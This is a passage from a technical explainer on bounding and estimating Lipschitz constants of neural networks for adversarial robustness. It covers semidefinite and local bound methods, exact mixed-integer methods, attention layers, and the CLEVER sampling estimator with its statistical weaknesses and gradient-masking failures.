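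Rescaling can also make the bound smaller. In g, changing the first ReLU's incoming weight from 3 to √3 and its outgoing weight from 1 to √3 reduces the norm product from 4.47 to 4, the smallest value rescaling can give for g.

| Method | l2 bound on the constant of g |
|---|---|
| Norm product | 4.47 |
| Norm product after the best rescaling | 4 |
| LipSDP with one multiplier per layer | 3.24 |
| LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron | 3 |
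| SeqLip | 3 |
| True constant | 2 |

Kuang and colleagues tested rescaling on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The norm product was 26.78. Optimising the scaling factors lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about 11% of the time. They report that the difference between the rescaled and ECLipsE bounds almost disappears on networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

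The norm product for this MNIST network is only 1.5 times the ECLipsE bound, compared with factors of 10² to 10²⁰ in earlier experiments, so the slack can vary widely. The true constant could still be well below 17.88.

A second kind of slack comes from ignoring biases, the constants that a layer adds before its activation function. LipSDP compares two inputs to the same network, so the biases cancel out and the constant it proves must hold for every network with the same weights, whatever the biases. The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1) has the same weights as g but a different bias, and its slope is 3 between x = 0 and x = 1. So no method that uses only the weights can prove a constant below 3 for g.

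Wider layers can make the bound far looser. Kuang and colleagues describe a layer of ReLUs whose incoming weights are all 1 and whose outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. With 100 ReLUs, the norm product is 100. If all the biases are equal, the ReLUs cancel in pairs and the output never changes, so the true constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1 instead, the slope is −50 for inputs between −1 and 1. A semidefinite method must return the same bound in both cases, so it can't prove a constant below 50 for the flat function. Kuang and colleagues argue that this looseness can multiply from layer to layer.

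Dead neurons are units whose output is the same for every input. Kuang and colleagues give this pair as an example:

```
y = ReLU(1000x)
z = ReLU(−1000y)
```

The norm product is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶, but the true constant is 0, because y is never negative, so the input to the second ReLU is never positive and z is always 0. Semidefinite methods also give 10⁶, because they still allow both ReLUs to have a slope of 1. Checking the range of y is enough to find the true constant.

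In a 2026 paper that Kuang and colleagues cite, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler try to reduce some of this slack by combining semidefinite programming with an exponential-time search. Local methods also use information about ranges but require less computation.

### Fast-Lip on a small network

A local method only needs to bound the gradient inside a ball around one input. Many ReLUs can't switch within a small ball, so their slopes are known exactly. Fast-Lip, which Weng and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper on fast certified bounds, uses this fact in deep ReLU networks.

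The following network has two inputs and three ReLUs, and its output is the margin between two classes:

```
A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2)
B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
C = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)
margin = 2A + B + 4C − 2
```

At the input (0, 0), A is 2 and the other two ReLUs are 0, so the margin is 2. This example uses the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around that input.

Fast-Lip first finds the range of each ReLU's input over the ball. In this example, each range extends 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1 on either side of the value at the centre.

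| ReLU | Range of its input | State in the ball | Contribution to the gradient of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 3 | always on | (2, 2) |
| B | −1 to 1 | uncertain | (0, 0) or (1, −1) |
| C | −4 to −2 | always off | (0, 0) |

It then bounds each coordinate of the gradient. ReLUs that are always on contribute a fixed amount. To this it adds all the positive contributions from the uncertain ReLUs to get the coordinate's largest possible value, and all the negative ones to get its smallest. The first coordinate therefore lies between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2, so their largest absolute values are 3 and 2. Because changes to the input are measured in the l-infinity norm, the local Lipschitz constant is bounded using the gradient's l1 norm. The bound is 3 + 2 = 5, and the guaranteed distance is 2/5 = 0.4.

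The true local constant is 4, because the gradient is (3, 1) when B is on and (2, 2) when it is off. Fast-Lip gets 5 by adding the 3 from the first gradient to the second 2 from the other, although no input has both. The change (−0.5, −0.5) reaches the decision boundary at the true distance of 0.5, so the tightness ratio is 0.8.

The norm product for the same network is 2 × 7 = 14, which guarantees a distance of 0.14. The exact global constant is 12, which would guarantee 0.17. That value comes from inputs where C is on, and these lie far outside the ball. A local bound that ignores them can therefore guarantee a larger distance, even if it is loose.

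In deeper networks, Fast-Lip must also find the input ranges of ReLUs in later layers. Weng and colleagues do this by replacing each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative with two parallel lines, one never above it and one never below it. For a ReLU whose input y ranges from −1 to 1, the lines are 0.5y and 0.5(y + 1). Because the resulting bounds are linear, their extreme values over the ball have a simple formula. The method then works through the layers, keeping a lower and an upper bound on every entry of the combined gradient. Each step assumes these entries can all reach their worst values together, so the bound gets looser with depth.

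Fast-Lip is fast because it only needs matrix operations. Weng and colleagues timed it on one processor core, with input changes measured in the l-infinity norm. It took about 0.2 seconds per MNIST image for a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, and 1.1 seconds for a three-layer one. A method based on linear programming, which bounds the margin without a Lipschitz constant, took 21 and 53 seconds on the same two networks.

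### Tighter local bounds and the size of the ball

Researchers later tried to avoid treating every entry separately. RecurJac (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2019) recursively bounds a network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Xu and Sivaranjani say this approach gives tighter bounds because it analyses how activation functions combine across layers. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), Shi and colleagues also passed bounds through the Jacobian layer by layer, and their method can be combined with a search that splits the problem into smaller cases.

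ECLipsE-Gen-Local, from 2025, adds local information to the semidefinite approach. It sets a separate slope range for each neuron instead of allowing every ReLU's slope to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The slope is exactly 1 for a ReLU that stays on throughout the ball and exactly 0 for one that stays off. The method works forwards through the network, using its bounds on earlier layers to narrow the slope ranges in the next. For g in the ball of radius 0.5 around x = 1, both ReLUs stay on, so the bound falls from 3 to the true value of 2. The amount of computation remains proportional to the number of layers, and one variant replaces all the semidefinite programs with formulas.

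All of these methods work best on small balls. If no ReLU can switch within a ball, the network is linear there, and the local constant is the norm of the gradient at the ball's centre. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, their bounds approached this norm as the ball shrank.

A larger ball can raise the true local constant, as the earlier one-dimensional examples showed. It also widens the range of each ReLU's input, so more ReLUs become uncertain and the bound can rise further above the true constant. In the three-ReLU example, increasing the radius from 0.5 to 1.6 makes all three uncertain. The true local constant rises from 4 to 12, and Fast-Lip's bound rises from 5 to 13, close to the norm product of 14. The higher bound reduces the guaranteed distance from 0.4 to 0.15.

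In a deep network, wider ranges in one layer widen the ranges in the next. Kuang and colleagues note that this kind of bound propagation becomes uninformative on large regions. This is a particular problem for robust networks. The proven distance cannot exceed the ball's radius, so proving a large distance requires a large ball, where the bounds are loosest.

### Exact constants

An exact method must rule out the combinations of ReLU states that no input can produce. LipMIP, which Jordan and Dimakis published in 2020, does this with mixed-integer programming. Its constraints tie the 0-or-1 variable for each uncertain ReLU to the unit's actual input, bias included. The solver looks for the input and combination of ReLU states with the largest gradient norm. In the three-ReLU example, only B is uncertain in the smaller ball, so there are two cases, and both give 4.

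Luo and colleagues report that LipMIP computes exact Lipschitz constants for changes measured in l1 or l-infinity. Its weakness is again the exponential number of patterns. Luo and colleagues also report that, under a standard assumption about computation, no fast algorithm can even approximate the constant well for every network.

Branch and bound reaches the exact constant gradually. It divides the ball into parts, bounds the constant on each part with a fast method, and keeps the largest result as the bound for the whole ball. It then divides the part with the largest bound and repeats the process. In the example, one cut along the line x₁ = x₂ is enough. B is on in one half, where the gradient is (3, 1), and off in the other, where it is (2, 2). Both gradients have norm 4, so the bound falls from 5 to the exact constant, 4. If the search runs out of time, its current bound is still valid.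 LipBaB, by Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), uses this approach to compute exact constants for ReLU networks.

### Attention has no global constant

Every method so far depends on the Lipschitz constant being finite. Brau and colleagues note that this is true of networks built from standard layers, except attention, the main component of the transformers behind today's language models. An attention layer processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a list of numbers. It replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, usually after multiplying them by weight matrices. To get the weights in the average, the layer computes dot products between the tokens and applies a function called softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

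Two tokens with one number each are enough to show the problem. If all the weight matrices equal 1, the layer replaces the first token s with

```
(share of s) · s + (share of t) · t,     shares proportional to e^(s·s) and e^(s·t)
```

where t is the second token. At s = 0, both shares are 1/2 and the output is t/2. If s increases slightly, the share of t rises at a rate of t/4. Since this share is multiplied by t, the output rises at a rate of t²/4, plus 1/2 from the first token's own share. The slope is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. It has no upper limit, so no finite constant covers all inputs. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

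On a bounded set of inputs, the constant is finite, and Luo and colleagues list three bounds for it in l2. The bound from Hu and colleagues (2024) grows with the square of both the input's size and the number of tokens. Castin and colleagues (2024) improved the dependence on the number of tokens. Yudin and colleagues (2025) added a term that measures how much the attention shares can change at the actual input. This term is largest when a token's attention is evenly split between two others and close to zero when nearly all of it goes to one token.

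In the two-token example with s = 0 and t = 10, the true local constant is about 25.5. Yudin and colleagues' bound is about 101, Castin and colleagues' is about 520 on the ball of radius 10 around zero, and Hu and colleagues' is about 1,200 even for a tiny ball. If the tokens are 10 and −10 instead, each attends almost entirely to itself, and the layer leaves both nearly unchanged. Yudin and colleagues' bound is then about 1, which is correct, while Hu and colleagues' is about 2,400.

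The 2025 formula is therefore a large improvement for some inputs, but its value depends on the input. To guarantee a distance, we would have to maximise it over a whole ball around that input, where attention may become more evenly split. The formula also covers only one attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer. A transformer stacks many such layers, and multiplying their bounds has the same problem as the norm product. If the bound for each of 12 layers were four times too large, as in the first two-token example, the combined bound would be about 17 million times too large.

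## How does CLEVER estimate the distance from sampled gradients?

The methods in the previous section prove that their Lipschitz constant is large enough, but on large networks the proof tends to be very slow or very loose. Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) in 2018 to work on networks of any size without such a proof. It computes the margin's gradient at many random points near the input, estimates statistically how large the gradient can get, and divides the margin by that estimate.

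Backpropagation needs only one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient at a single point. Finding the largest gradient in a ball is much harder. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528, far too many for an exhaustive search. The largest gradient in a random sample can't exceed the true maximum and usually falls short of it, so dividing the margin by the sampled maximum tends to give too large a distance. CLEVER tries to correct for this by extrapolating beyond the sample.

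### The algorithm

For an input x₀ and one rival class, the procedure is:

```
repeat for each of N_b batches:
    draw N_s random points from the ball of radius R around x₀
    compute the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each point
    keep the largest value
fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the N_b largest values
score = min( margin at x₀ / end-point of the fit,  R )
```

The end-point is the largest value possible under the fitted distribution, and CLEVER uses it in place of the local cross-Lipschitz constant. Suppose the margin is 2.1, the largest sampled norm is 4.0 and the fitted end-point is 4.2. The score is then 2.1/4.2 = 0.5, whereas using the largest sampled norm would give 0.525. The score is capped at R for the same reason as the guaranteed local bound.

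This is the targeted score, which concerns a change to one particular class. For the untargeted score, Weng and colleagues repeat the procedure for each of the other classes and take the smallest result.

All the CLEVER paper's experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points and a radius of 5, or 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. On one graphics card, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, 5.0 for ResNet-50 and 8.9 for Inception-v3, all ImageNet classifiers, so a full targeted score takes about 24, 42 and 74 minutes respectively. ImageNet classifiers usually choose between 1,000 classes, so an untargeted score for one image on Inception-v3 would take more than seven weeks at that rate.

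The instructions for the *CLEVER* code (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) suggest using the score against the runner-up as a rough substitute, because the runner-up is usually one of the easiest classes to reach. But the runner-up may not be the class that determines the bound, as in the earlier example with "truck".

The choice of radius matters because most sampled points fall near the ball's surface. In 3,072 dimensions, half of all points drawn uniformly from a ball are more than 99.97% of the way from its center to its surface. With R = 5, the l2 score for a CIFAR-10 image therefore depends almost entirely on gradients at a distance of about 5. The untargeted attacks on one of the CIFAR-10 networks needed an average l2 change of only 0.195. The gradients that determine whether such a small change can succeed lie much nearer the image, where CLEVER almost never samples.

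### The extreme value theorem

The extrapolation relies on the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, which describes the largest of n independent random numbers from the same distribution. This maximum tends to rise as n grows, so the theorem first shifts and rescales it by amounts that depend on n. If the result approaches a fixed distribution that isn't concentrated on a single value, that distribution must be of the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull type. Gumbel and Fréchet distributions have no upper limit. A reverse Weibull distribution has an end-point E, and the probability that the maximum is at most y is

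```
exp( −((E − y) / s)^k )     for y below E
1                           for y at or above E
```

where s sets the scale and k the shape.

For example, if n numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that all are below 1 − t/n is (1 − t/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−t) as n grows. This limit is a reverse Weibull distribution with shape 1, and its end-point corresponds to the true upper bound, 1.

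If the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant, its gradient norms also have an upper limit. This rules out a Fréchet distribution, and Weng and colleagues take it as a reason to use the reverse Weibull. But some bounded variables have maxima that approach a Gumbel distribution, so the limit alone doesn't prove that the reverse Weibull is correct. One such variable exceeds y with probability exp(1 − 1/(1 − y)) for y between 0 and 1.

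ReLU networks don't strictly meet the theorem's condition. Weng and colleagues show that with one hidden layer, the gradient norm can take only a finite number of values, because it is constant on each linear piece of the network. Deeper ReLU networks also have a finite number of pieces. As the batches grow, each one eventually contains a point from the steepest piece, so every batch maximum equals the Lipschitz constant and there is no distribution left to fit. Real networks have so many pieces that batches of practical size may never be large enough for this to happen.

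Even where the condition holds, the theorem describes only the limit of infinitely large batches. It doesn't say how far the fitted end-point may be from the true one with 1,024 points per batch, and a simple function shows that the error can be large. Let u be the distance moved in one fixed direction in a 3,072-dimensional space, and let the margin be

```
g = 2.5 − 4u − 2u²
```

The gradient has length 4 + 4u, so on the l2 ball of radius 1 it reaches its maximum of 8 at u = 1. But random points in the ball almost never lie far from the center in any particular direction, so the standard deviation of u is only 0.018. The largest u among 512,000 points is typically about 0.085, where the gradient length is 4.34. A reverse Weibull fit to the batch maxima would put the end-point at roughly 4.5, little more than half the true constant. The resulting score of about 0.56 exceeds the true distance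 of 0.5.

Taking more samples barely helps. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same scores as 500, and they suggest doubling the number of batches until the score stops changing. In this example, going from 50 batches to 500 raises the largest sampled gradient from about 4.31 to 4.34. The score appears stable long before any sample comes near the steepest point.

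The end-point is also hard to estimate from the shape of the data, because when k is large, a reverse Weibull distribution looks almost the same as a Gumbel distribution, which has no end-point. With k = 20, the end-point lies about 16 standard deviations above a typical batch maximum, and with k = 1,500 it lies more than 1,000 above. With 500 batch maxima, it would be difficult to tell these two distributions apart.

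### Testing the fit

Weng and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the reverse Weibull distribution describes their data. For every value y, the test compares the share of batch maxima that are at most y with the share the fitted distribution predicts. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the maxima come from that distribution.

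Weng and colleagues counted a fit as good if the p-value was above 0.05. Between 93.3% and 100% of the estimates met this threshold, depending on the network, norm and rival class. The lowest share came from an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose outputs are capped at a fixed limit.

This support is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The usual p-values assume a distribution chosen before seeing the data, but here the same 500 maxima were used both to fit the parameters and to test the fit, which makes the gap smaller and the p-value larger. The original code raises the p-value further by trying several starting values for the shape and keeping the fit with the highest p-value. At a threshold of 0.05, a valid test should reject about one in twenty correct fits by chance, but for several networks this test rejected none among hundreds of images, which suggests that the p-values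 are too high.

The test is also insensitive to the largest maxima, which carry much of the information about the end-point. With 500 maxima, the usual threshold allows a gap of about 0.06. Moving the 25 largest maxima much further out would change the gap by at most 0.05, so the test might not detect it. As the example with u shows, distributions with very different end-points can fit the middle of the data well.

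### Comparison with attacks

Weng and colleagues had no true distances for their networks, so they compared CLEVER scores with attack distances. They used 11 networks, four each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The four for each smaller dataset were:

- a network with one hidden layer and softplus activations, with as many hidden units as Hein and Andriushchenko's
- a seven-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image
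- the convolutional network with defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the class probabilities produced by an earlier one
- the convolutional network with bounded ReLUs, also proposed as a defence.

The ImageNet models were MobileNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, whose architectures differ considerably.

Weng et al. computed targeted scores for 500 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, skipping those that the network misclassified. Each image had three target classes: the runner-up, a random class and the class with the lowest predicted probability. They also computed untargeted scores for 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

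The CLEVER paper uses two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack minimises the size of the change to the image plus a penalty for failing to cause a misclassification. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) repeatedly moves every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Fifty steps of I-FGSM were not enough for the distilled networks, so the paper uses more steps for them. Both attacks eventually succeeded on every image, so the average distances include the images that were hardest to attack.

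On the ImageNet models with random targets, the average l2 score was between 46% and 78% of the average CW distance. The l-infinity scores were much further below the distances found by attacks. For ResNet-50, the average score was 0.002, while I-FGSM needed a change of 0.012.

The code's instructions work through one ImageNet photograph of a bustard, a large bird, with ResNet-50. This example used 100 batches of 512 points.

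| Target class | CLEVER score (l2) | CW attack distance (l2) | Score divided by attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan (runner-up) | 0.132 | 0.160 | 0.83 |
| Pay-phone (random) | 0.612 | 0.820 | 0.75 |
| Chickadee (least likely) | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.76 |

The scores correctly indicate that the ptarmigan is by far the easiest of the three targets.

Weng and colleagues concluded that a large gap between the score and the attack distance may mean that a better attack exists, but a loose bound can also cause the gap, even with the exact local constant. They also concluded that CW is a strong l2 attack because its distances were close to the scores. A close match may instead result from two errors that partly cancel out, since a loose bound lowers the score and an underestimated constant raises it. On the bounded-ReLU network for MNIST, some average scores were above the attack distances.

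### The slope-based estimator

Wood and Zhang applied extreme value theory to Lipschitz constants in 1996, before CLEVER. They estimated the constant of a function with one input by drawing pairs of points, computing the slope |g(x) − g(y)| / |x − y| for each pair, and fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest slopes. Weng and colleagues applied this approach to their networks under the name SLOPE.

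The following average l2 distances are for random target classes. The last column shows the slope-based values before Weng and colleagues capped them at the radius of 5.

| Network | CW attack | CLEVER | Slope-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.833 | 1.432 | 8.102 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.005 | 1.227 | 9.619 |
| MNIST, distilled | 2.240 | 1.340 | 9.493 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.923 | 2.565 | 37.531 |
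| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.673 | 0.597 | 4.806 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.372 | 0.146 | 2.497 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.624 | 0.307 | 4.279 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.303 | 0.103 | 2.944 |

The slope-based values are between 4 and 20 times the attack distances, so they are useless as lower bounds.

A linear margin shows why the slope-based method fails in high dimensions. The slope between two points equals the gradient's length L only if the line between them is parallel to the gradient. In 3,072 dimensions, a random line is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the typical slope is about L/55. Even the steepest of 512,000 such slopes would usually be less than L/10, so dividing the margin by it would give a distance more than ten times too large. Extrapolation would correct only part of this error. CLEVER needs only one sample for a linear margin, because the gradient's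 length is the slope in the steepest direction. For a nonlinear margin, it must still find where the gradient is largest, which is also difficult with random sampling in high dimensions.

### Second-order CLEVER

CLEVER assumes that the margin could fall at the steepest rate in the ball all the way to the boundary, even if the gradient at the input is much smaller. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) derived a bound from the gradient at the input and a limit on how fast that gradient can change. The limit uses the Hessian H, the matrix of the margin's second derivatives, so the margin must be twice differentiable, as it is in networks with tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations.

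For any change δ, Taylor's theorem provides a point z on the line between x₀ and x₀ + δ such that

```
g(x₀ + δ) = g(x₀) + ∇g(x₀) · δ + ½ δᵀ H(z) δ
```

Let b be the dual norm of the gradient at x₀. By Hölder's inequality, the middle term is at least −b‖δ‖. Let a be the largest factor by which the Hessian can stretch a change anywhere in the ball, with the change measured in the p-norm and the result in the dual q-norm. The last term is then at least −½a‖δ‖², so

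```
g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − b‖δ‖ − ½ a‖δ‖²
```

The right-hand side reaches zero when ‖δ‖ equals

```
( −b + √(b² + 2a·margin) ) / a
```

The bound is the smaller of this value and R. If a is close to zero, the margin is nearly linear and the formula approaches margin/b.

The published theorem defines b with the p-norm of the gradient, but its proof only works with the q-norm. As with the first-order bound, the wrong norm can give a false guarantee. In the earlier linear example, the printed definition would give a bound of 0.5 for l-infinity changes, although the true distance is 0.286. For l2 changes, p and q are both 2, so the misprint doesn't affect the paper's experiments.

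For the margin 2.5 − 4u − 2u², both b and a are 4, and the formula gives (−4 + √36)/4 = 0.5, which is the true distance. The first-order bound is only 2.5/8 ≈ 0.31, even with the exact local constant of 8. The Hessian is the same everywhere, so one sample would be enough to find a.

The second-order bound is worse than the first-order bound if the gradient changes direction or size quickly but never gets very long. Suppose the margin is 1, the gradient's length is 1 at the input and at most 2 in the ball, and a is 20. The first-order bound is 1/2 = 0.5, while the second-order bound is (−1 + √41)/20 ≈ 0.27.

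Second-order CLEVER computes b directly and estimates a by sampling. In the l2 norm, the stretching factor at a single point is the Hessian's largest singular value. Weng and colleagues find this value by power iteration at each sampled point, then fit a reverse Weibull distribution as before. This estimate of a has the same weaknesses as the first-order estimate of L, and power iteration also approaches each value from below.

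The method doesn't suit ReLU networks. Their Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so sampling it would give an estimate of a = 0. The formula would then return the margin divided by the length of the gradient at the input, without accounting for the kinks where the slope changes.

Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on a seven-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 network with tanh activations and a validation accuracy of 72.6%. They used 100 batches of 200 points for both. The table shows average l2 values.

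| Target class | First-order score | Second-order score | CW attack distance | Share of images with a larger second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 82% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 | 24% |
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 | 46% |

When the target was the runner-up class, the second-order score was larger than the first-order score for most images, and for those images it was 58% larger on average. With random targets, the first-order score was usually larger. All the average scores were between about a seventh and a quarter of the attack distances, so using second derivatives did little to bring the scores closer to those distances on this network.

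Weng and colleagues suggest that the second-order approximation is probably more accurate where its score is larger. That would follow if both scores were guaranteed lower bounds, because the larger of two valid lower bounds is closer to the true distance. But both scores are estimates, and one may be larger because its sampling missed more of the steep or strongly curved region.

### Software and later estimators

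The original code first collects and saves the gradient samples, then fits the distribution, so users can repeat the fit without running the network again. According to *CLEVER*, scores may vary slightly between runs because the points are random. The code also supports second-order scores and includes 18 ImageNet models.

A second implementation is part of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks, defences and robustness measures. Its *art.metrics* module has one function for targeted scores and another for untargeted ones, and both support the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Users must choose the norm, the radius, the number of batches and the batch size, since none of these has a default value. These settings can change the score substantially, so two scores from the library are comparable only if they were computed with the same settings, which readers can't check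 if a report gives only the score.

The library's functions also create a pool of random points, by default ten times the batch size, so batches of 1,024 give a pool of 10,240. If all 500 batches come from this pool, they contain at most 10,240 different points instead of 512,000. About one batch in ten would include the pool's steepest point and so have the same maximum. The extreme value theorem assumes independent samples, and the repeated values make the 500 maxima less informative than independent ones would be.

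CLEVER is still the extreme value method that Luo and colleagues present in their 2026 survey of Lipschitz estimation. They also describe a way to search for steep points instead of relying on random samples. The search uses Adam, a standard training algorithm, to maximise the gradient's length. Luo and colleagues used such numerical searches to check the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions. On the margin 2.5 − 4u − 2u², a search confined to the ball would move steadily in the direction of u and find the true constant, 8, which half a million random points miss. On a real network, the search can stop at a local peak, so it also underestimates the constant unless it finds the highest peak.

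## When does CLEVER report more than the true distance?

If CLEVER underestimates the largest gradient in the ball around an input, its score is larger than the exact local bound. Such a score may still be below the true distance, because the exact local bound usually is. Unless the radius R caps one of them, the two errors multiply:

```
score / true distance
    = (exact local bound / true distance) × (exact constant / estimated constant)
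```

Suppose the bound computed with the exact Lipschitz constant is 60% of the true distance. If CLEVER estimates the constant at 80% of its true value, the score is 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the true distance, so it is still a lower bound despite the error. If CLEVER estimates the constant at half its true value, the score is 0.6/0.5 = 120% of the true distance, and an adversarial example exists at a distance that the score suggests is safe.

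An attack can expose this error even when the true distance is unknown, because any score above the attack distance must be too large. A score below the attack distance may also be too large, so the number of exposed errors is only a minimum.

### Scores above the attack distance

For the three ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues counted how often the l2 score exceeded the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack.

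| Network | Least likely target | Random target | Runner-up target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

On Inception-v3, CLEVER's estimate reportedly exceeded the size of the change found by the attack by a fairly small amount. It may exceed the true distance by more, because the attack may not have found the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

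Even when the average CLEVER score is below the average CW distance, individual scores can exceed the true distance. With random targets on Inception-v3, the averages were 0.466 and 0.595, yet almost a quarter of the scores were provably too large.

None of the l-infinity scores for these networks exceeded an attack distance. This is weak evidence that the estimated constants were right, because the average l-infinity scores were only about a tenth to a third of the attack distances. An estimated constant could be far too small and still give a score below the attack distance.

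On three of the smaller networks, even the average l2 score was above the average CW distance for at least one type of target.

| Network | Target class | Average CLEVER score | Average CW distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 2.565 | 1.923 | 1.33 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Runner-up | 1.583 | 1.404 | 1.13 |
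| MNIST, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 1.383 | 1.128 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.599 | 0.262 | 2.29 |

Two results suggested that the scores for the bounded-ReLU network might be unreliable. The network had the lowest share of acceptable fits in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and its scores kept changing as Weng and colleagues added batches, so they recommended more samples for it. One possible cause is the cap on each unit's output. The slope is zero above the cap, so points that push many units past it have small gradients.

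There were no such warning signs for the two networks with one hidden layer. Every fit passed the test, and the scores barely depended on the number of batches. The scores also changed little with the target class. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 0.620, 0.597 and 0.599 for the least likely, random and runner-up classes, while the CW distances were 1.123, 0.673 and 0.262. The average score was therefore below the CW distance for the two harder targets but more than twice the CW distance for the easiest one. On MNIST, the average scores stayed between 1.383 and 1.432, while the CW distance fell from 2.575 for the least likely class to 1.128 for the runner-up.

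The untargeted averages were below the attack distances for all eight MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. An untargeted score is the smallest of the targeted scores, so an inflated score for one class has no effect if another class has a lower score. If the scores for all the classes are too high, the untargeted score is too high as well.

### Why random points miss steep regions

Suppose a margin is steep only at inputs that lie more than R/4 from the centre of the ball in one particular direction. That part of the ball fits inside a smaller ball of radius R√(1 − 1/16) ≈ 0.968R. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a ball's volume is proportional to the 3,072nd power of its radius, so the steep region's share of the volume is at most

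```
(1 − 1/16)^(3072/2)  <  e^(−3072/32)  =  e^(−96)  ≈  2 × 10^(−42)
```

The chance that any of 512,000 random points lands in this region is below about 10⁻³⁶. But the region extends from a quarter of the radius to the surface, and an attack can follow a straight path from the input directly into it.

The effect is stronger for ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 coordinates. With R = 5, the farthest that any of 512,000 sampled points moves in a fixed direction is typically about 0.06. The CW attack on ResNet-50 needed an average change of 0.647 for random targets, so the sampled points cover less than a tenth of the attack's path to the boundary.

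This argument shows what sampling can miss, but not how often real networks are steep in such places. Finding out requires the exact constant, which Jordan and Dimakis (2020) computed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* for small networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. The networks had three hidden layers of 20 units, and the region was an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1. On average, the largest gradient in a plain random sample was 42% below the exact constant. CLEVER's estimate was 37% below it, so the extrapolation closed only about an eighth of the gap.

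If CLEVER's estimate of the local Lipschitz constant is 37% too low, its score is 1/0.63 ≈ 1.59 times the bound that the exact constant would give. The score then exceeds the true distance whenever that bound is more than 63% of the true distance.

CLEVER can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant and so report too small a distance. On networks with ten inputs that Jordan and Dimakis trained on synthetic data, the largest sampled gradient was 33% too low, but CLEVER's constant was 28% too high. Extrapolation raised the estimate too much here, although it hadn't raised it enough in the other experiment. A user can't apply a fixed correction to the score, because the size and direction of the error depend on the network.

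### Goodfellow's staircase

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are uninformative even though small input changes can still cause misclassification. It can make attacks fail, so measurements based on attacks can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that CLEVER fails for the same reason and so doesn't solve this problem. CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, and that estimate can exceed the true distance.

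His example starts with an ordinary, easily fooled network g and puts a staircase function in front of it. The staircase rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255:

```
h(x) = ceil(255x) / 255
f(x) = g(h(x))
```

Images normally store pixels as multiples of 1/255, so f and g give the same outputs on such images, and any stored image that fools g also fools f. But h is flat except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing on a jump. Every sampled gradient of f is therefore zero, so the estimated constant is zero and the CLEVER score equals its maximum, R.

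The staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it lies outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow fixes this by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step's width, the slope is 1/δ on the ramp and 0 elsewhere. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, and as δ shrinks, the chance of sampling a non-zero slope approaches zero.

The ramps must be extremely narrow, because each sampled image has thousands of coordinates and a single coordinate on a ramp usually produces a non-zero gradient. With N sampled images of d coordinates each, about N·d·δ coordinates land on a ramp. For a CIFAR-10 image at CLEVER's usual settings, N·d is 512,000 × 3,072, or about 1.6 billion.

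| Relative ramp width δ | Expected coordinates on a ramp | Chance that every sampled gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 315 million | practically 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,573 | practically 0 |
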